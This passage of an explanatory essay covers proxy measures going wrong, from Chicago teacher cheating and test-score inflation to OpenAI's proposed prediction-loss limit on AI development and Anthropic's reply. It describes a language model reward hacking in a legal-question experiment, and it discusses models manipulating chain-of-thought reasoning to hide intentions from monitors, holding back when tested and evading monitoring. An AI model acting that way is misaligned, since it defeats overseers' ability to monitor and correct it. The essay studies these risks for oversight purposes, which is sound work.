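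Teachers also seemed to respond to the threshold for probation. Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national average in reading, and teachers cheated most often for pupils who had scored somewhat below that average the year before.

### Tracking the correlation while a model trains

Developers can compare a proxy with the goal thousands of times during a single training run. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy reward counted citations, legal terms and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. They also recorded a true reward, which they did not use for training, of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

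The proxy reward climbed steadily, while accuracy on 320 separate questions fell from 50% to 7.2%. The model had mostly stopped answering, and the share of its responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% before training to 10.9% afterwards. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, but the model had learned to write until it reached its length limit, which cut the answer off. It may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

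Sahoo and Shenk tracked the *rolling correlation* between the two rewards over a moving window of 128 responses. They expect it to be near 1 if the proxy still tracks the goal and near or below 0 if it no longer does. In their experiment, the correlation stayed around 0 and ended at −0.020.

That value is hard to interpret. With 128 independent responses, chance alone will often produce correlations of up to about 0.17 in either direction between unrelated rewards. The calculation also divides by how much each reward varies, and by the end of training neither may have varied much. Most responses had reached the length limit, and about nine in ten had a true reward of 0. In the extreme case where only one response in the window contains an answer, and the answer is right, that response alone determines the correlation, which is its proxy reward, in standard deviations from the average, divided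 by 11.3. The correlation is +0.18 if the response scored two standard deviations above the average and −0.18 if it scored two below. The correlation is undefined if no response contains an answer, but also if the model gets everything right, so an undefined value does not always indicate a problem.

The average true reward would also have hidden the collapse. During training, the model went from 50% right and 40% wrong on the 320 questions to 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong. The average, which is the share right minus the share wrong, fell only from 0.10 to 0.035.

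Simply plotting accuracy and the share of questions answered would have worked better. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of the 476-step training run. A team watching accuracy could have stopped within the first tenth of the run.

Another of the researchers' diagnostics, a score for how lawyerly a response looks, rose from 0.84 to 0.98 as the model got worse. The score depended mainly on length, which the proxy also rewarded. An audit measure that relies on the same features as the proxy will share its errors.

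### What to do when the check fails

The right response depends on how the gap between score and goal arose. Koretz distinguishes two causes of score inflation that don't involve cheating. In *reallocation*, teachers spend more time on the topics a test emphasises and less on others that matter. Pupils know the tested topics, but the score exaggerates their knowledge of the whole subject. In *coaching*, teachers exploit incidental features of the test. One preparation book told pupils to memorise common whole-number side lengths of right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5, so they could answer questions on Pythagoras's theorem without understanding it.

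**Changing the measure** suits both problems. Test designers can vary the format and numbers to make coaching harder, and sample more of the subject to discourage reallocation. These proposals are sensible, but Koretz (2005) says in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that they still need evaluation. Koretz also warns that matching a test more closely to the official curriculum is not enough. Sahoo and Shenk suggest other repairs they have not tested, such as rewarding correct answers and asking for the answer first. A repair may help with only one kind of error. In the study by Quinn and colleagues, revised marking criteria made an AI judge pass fewer failed attempts but did not significantly improve its overall agreement with the true results.

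**Retiring the measure** makes sense when the gains are almost entirely false. Kentucky dropped its state test after 1998, according to the Lexington Institute's *Can Americans Trust Their National Report Card?* But a new test makes it hard to compare results over time. reardon and colleagues found that only 17% of state results were comparable between 2013 and 2015, when many states were changing tests. Scores may also inflate fastest in a new test's first years, while teachers are learning what it contains.

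**Lowering the stakes** reduces the reason to manipulate results. After Chicago introduced probation for schools and stopped promoting pupils who failed the test, cheating increased in low-scoring classes but not in others. In classes whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below the average, the two policies raised the cheating rate on a given test by about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Cheating rose even though the city had not yet closed and restaffed any elementary school on probation. Teachers can also feel strong pressure to raise scores without formal penalties, as they did in the district where the first study to identify score inflation took place.

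Lowering the stakes also has drawbacks. Education Week (1998) reported that outside reviewers in Kentucky were "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" without changes to the test. Following their advice would have delayed teachers' bonuses by at least two years, and some educators feared that the programme would lose credibility.

Some critics deny that high stakes inflate scores. *Source of Lake Wobegon* blames cheating instead, and objects that the case against high stakes relies heavily on one experiment in an unnamed district with unnamed tests. The Chicago results suggest that both explanations are partly right, since higher stakes led to more cheating. Jacob and Levitt add that better test security could prevent much of this cheating at fairly low cost, without lowering the stakes.

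**Adding measures** can improve an estimate even when one of them is inflated. The true two-year changes in state and NAEP scores have a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83, so the state test still carries useful information. A method from reardon and colleagues subtracts the average inflation from the state's gain, then combines the result with NAEP, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Because it corrects only for average inflation, it would have been badly wrong for Kentucky in 1994. It also works only while one of the measures stays free of pressure.

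**Auditing at random** gives everyone some chance of a check, but that chance may be too small to deter anyone. For years, Chicago retested about 100 classes annually, at first mostly at random. With roughly 5,000 classes in the grades that Jacob and Levitt studied, a cheating teacher faced about a 2% risk of a retest, and they knew of only one case in ten years that led to disciplinary action. Choosing suspicious classes finds far more cheating for the same money. Some random checks are still worthwhile because they show how common the problem is and can catch methods that the detector misses. The detector had not flagged any of the four classes that Chicago retested because of anonymous tips, but their reading scores fell by an average of 6.8 points.

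### Why the audit measure must not become a target

If the letters company paid a bonus for good results in the clerk's sample, staff would have a reason to find out which letters the clerk was tracing and give them special care. The sample would then overstate how well the company handles its other letters, and the company would need another audit to detect this.

NAEP's design offers some protection against optimising the score instead of the goal. It tests only a sample of pupils, gives different pupils different questions, and publishes results for states and some large city districts but not for individual schools. Head teachers therefore have no NAEP score to improve, but state officials do, which is why Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, call it low-stakes but "not no-stakes".

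An audit can itself come into question once people care about the outcome, as happened with Kentucky's 1998 NAEP results. Reading scores had risen, and a critic, Richard Innes, argued that the state had left more pupils with disabilities out of the sample. The federal statistics agency commissioned a study that estimated the missing pupils' NAEP scores from their results on Kentucky's own test, and concluded that the gain was genuine. Education Week (1999) quotes Innes's complaint that the study compared "apples to oranges". The Lexington Institute also objected to the use of a test so flawed that Kentucky had since abandoned it. Nobody showed that the state had excluded pupils to raise its scores. But the study relied on Kentucky's inflated test scores to check NAEP, which was supposed to audit those scores.

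An audit is useful only if it influences decisions about the proxy, and those decisions affect whoever introduced the proxy. According to Cech, Koretz told a 2008 forum of policymakers and educators that officials had often refused researchers' requests to study their testing systems, and proposed that federal law require independent evaluations.

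## Judging a proposed target: prediction loss as a limit on AI development

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far they develop their models until they can oversee them better. The limits would depend partly on how well a model predicts text. Prediction is the proxy, and the goal is to keep models from becoming more capable than people can safely monitor. Since the limits are only proposed, people can still examine the measure before anyone has a reason to distort it.

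### What prediction loss measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave like an assistant. Prediction loss measures only the result of pretraining.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a text, look up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, and take the negative natural logarithm. The average over all N tokens is the *loss*, also called log-perplexity:

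loss = −(1/N) Σ log p

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is their average, 0.84. A lower loss means better prediction. Developers keep the text used to measure the loss out of training, as they do with validation data.

OpenAI measured its models on held-out code from its own software. The table shows the main figures from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The third column converts each loss into the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

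| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

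### The case for a limit

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. They would then set the next limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI with him, supported the idea a week later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want safeguards in place before each step up.

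One argument for using loss is that developers can calculate it in the same way for years, whereas models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks, which then can't register further progress. Loss also falls whether the improvement comes from more computing power, better data or better algorithms, and whether people or AI systems found it, so a limit on loss would capture gains in efficiency that a limit on computing power would miss.

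Another argument is that a model with a lower loss may be able to do more where a monitor can't see it. OpenAI relies heavily on *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which a monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI tries not to train this reasoning directly, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide its intentions there. But the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages that developers do have to supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining, which lowers the loss, also lets them do more without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki suggests a successor to this kind of monitoring as the milestone.

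There may not be much time to agree on a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. It would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the recent rate, compared with nearly three years at the earlier one. METR, where Cotra works, estimates that the decline became four to ten times faster, depending on how the trend is fitted.

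Deciding how far apart successive limits should be is harder. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. On OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss were 0.60, but only 22% if it were 0.40.

### What loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

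The most basic problem is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. Most of the figures below come from *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 comes from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

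| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length. This training added 15.5 points for o1 and 22 for o3, but hardly changed their loss. A loss limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable.

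*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have done little to slow OpenAI down over that period.

In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but two indices of capability showed no matching change of pace, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that improving this can raise benchmark scores without changing loss much. If so, OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining since. A limit on loss would then slow development much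 more now than it would have two years ago.

Pachocki acknowledges that loss misses gains from reasoning, but the argument about oversight is a partial defence of using it as a limit. If o3 is more capable than GPT-4o because it reasons in writing, a monitor can read that reasoning. Abilities that come from pretraining may not leave such a record, so they may need a stricter limit. This defence gets weaker as models learn to manipulate what they write, which Pachocki says is already happening.

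### How much a limit could slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast capability grows when loss stays the same. The analysis covered 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its loss before reinforcement learning.

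At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also applies to the leading companies. Halving it might still be worthwhile, because researchers would have twice as long to improve monitoring before models reached a given level.

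The estimate that capability at a fixed loss rises 6.9 points a year comes from a period with no limit on loss. A limit could change that rate, just as a new policy can change the economic relations in the Lucas critique. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and staff into reinforcement learning, and capability at a fixed loss might then rise faster. But it might rise more slowly if reinforcement learning depends on a steady supply of better pretrained models.

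Kaplan objects that this shift to reinforcement learning would itself be dangerous. Training by reward gives a model more opportunities to learn unwanted behaviour, as the experiments on reward hacking showed. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore slow capability growth but make each new model less trustworthy. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much better developers get at finding faulty tasks in the extra time.

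### The same text in different tokens

A limit on prediction loss that applies to different models must also use the same unit for all of them. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well. For each model, the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens add up to 180 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. One model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 300.

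| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the passage | 180 nats | 180 nats |
| Tokens | 250 | 300 |
| Loss per token | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Loss per byte, if the passage has 1,000 bytes | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A limit of 0.70 per token would stop Model B and allow Model A. Measuring per byte removes the difference, because the passage has the same number of bytes however a model divides it into tokens.

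The problem affects both companies in this debate. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. Three OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was easy. The adjustment is easy, but the range of 0.68 to 0.70 can't serve as a limit for other companies without it.

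Measuring loss per byte does not correct for differences in training data. A model that has seen more code will predict code better, even if it is no better at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, refused to compare models trained on different data by their loss on a fixed text, and instead tested what the models could do. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a similar doubt about OpenAI's own curve, because OpenAI trained its newer models with more emphasis on code. Ivanov's results are more reassuring, since losses on code, web pages and other material were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to the estimate. But these were broad mixtures of text, and the correlation was sometimes weaker for a single dataset, such as one company's code.

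### When a worse score is better

With most of the measures discussed so far, people benefit from a good score. A limit on loss reverses that incentive, because a developer close to the limit benefits if its model appears to predict text worse than it can.

Leaked test items usually make a model look better than it is, but under a limit on prediction loss they would lower the model's loss and bring it closer to the limit, so developers would have a good reason to keep the test text out of their training data. They would also have reason to exclude similar text, to split text into fewer, longer tokens if the limit was per token, and to report the highest of several noisy loss measurements.

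A developer could even raise a model's loss without making the model less capable. Suppose the developer adds a meaningless token that never occurs in real text and gives it a 5% probability every time. All the other probabilities shrink to 95% of their former values, so the loss rises by −log 0.95, or about 0.05, on any text. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then measure 0.73 and pass a rule that forbids losses below 0.70. When using the model, the developer would block the extra token to restore the original probabilities. In a more extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could be extremely capable.

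An auditor who could inspect the model's probabilities would catch both tricks. Subtler changes to training would be harder to find, and Kaplan argues that a developer could make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability.

In the comments on Manheim's post, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the measure is very easy to game, because a developer can surely raise the loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Manheim replied that a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agreed that sabotage on a known dataset would be easy.

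Manheim and Stein-Perlman disagree less than it seems. Manheim's view is plausible under ordinary commercial pressure, because a developer wants good pretraining and pretraining directly improves loss. A binding limit gives the developer a reason to try sabotage, so Stein-Perlman's objection matters more in that case. Having an outsider choose fresh test text after training would prevent sabotage aimed at one dataset. It would not reveal the meaningless token, which raises the loss on every text, so the outsider would also need access to the model.

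Looking for results bunched just short of the limit, as researchers do with exam marks, would not help much. OpenAI's series contains only 13 models from about four years, too few to show a suspicious cluster.

The two also agreed that limiting pretraining alone is not enough. Stein-Perlman added that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while they waited, so capability could jump once the limit ended or someone stole the discoveries. Stein-Perlman would rather limit computing power or delay the use of new models. Companies would find it harder to evade a limit on computing power by making a test result look worse, but the limit would have to tighten as training became more efficient. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

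### What a combination of measures would have to show

Pachocki proposed using loss together with "other measurements", so the failures of loss do not refute the proposal, but they do make it depend heavily on those other measurements. OpenAI and its supporters would need to show that the measurements detect gains from reinforcement learning early enough to stop a model like o3. They would also need a loss figure that is comparable across companies, which probably requires an independent body to choose the text and run the test.

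The oversight milestone also needs a measure, and a developer that wants to cross the limit has the usual incentive to make its monitoring look better than it is. A company's announcement that it has a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring should therefore not be enough. In a more convincing test, outsiders would train models to misbehave in ways the developer doesn't know about, and the monitor would have to catch a pre-set share of these models.

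Kaplan proposes tracking three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the goal than loss is, but each is harder to measure.

- **Capability after training:** A developer facing a limit could test its model carelessly, and a model that recognises the test could hold back. Customers would notice if a released model was much better than its reported score, but nobody outside the company uses an internal one. The tests also have to stay hard enough to register progress.
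- **Evading monitoring:** If a test finds no evasion, the model may be unable to evade the monitor, or it may have evaded the test.
- **Speeding up AI research:** This comes closest to the danger that both companies describe, in which AI improves itself without human control. Measuring it requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, and the developer holds most of the data.

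Anthropic would also have to say what level of each measure should make a company stop. Kaplan suggests pairing the measures with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for a period before using a new frontier model to develop stronger AI. A fixed delay is easier to check than a capability score, though it does not get longer when a model turns out to be more dangerous.

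Both companies would have to specify how the measures combine. For example, the four OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison could face a capability limit of 140 and a loss limit set between GPT-4.5 and the other three. If crossing either limit stopped development, the rule would stop GPT-4.5 because of its loss, and o1 and o3 because of their capability. It would stop none of them if a model had to cross both. Stopping at either limit is stricter and also harder to evade, because a developer would have to make both results look worse.

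Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to get. A company could take one pretrained model, whose loss is therefore fixed, and apply increasing amounts of reinforcement learning to it. At each stage, the company would measure the model's capability and the share of planted misbehaviour that its monitor caught. If capability soon levelled off, a limit on loss would restrain AI development more than Ivanov's estimate suggests. If capability kept rising while the monitor caught less and less, the limit would not serve its purpose, even if every company reported its loss honestly.
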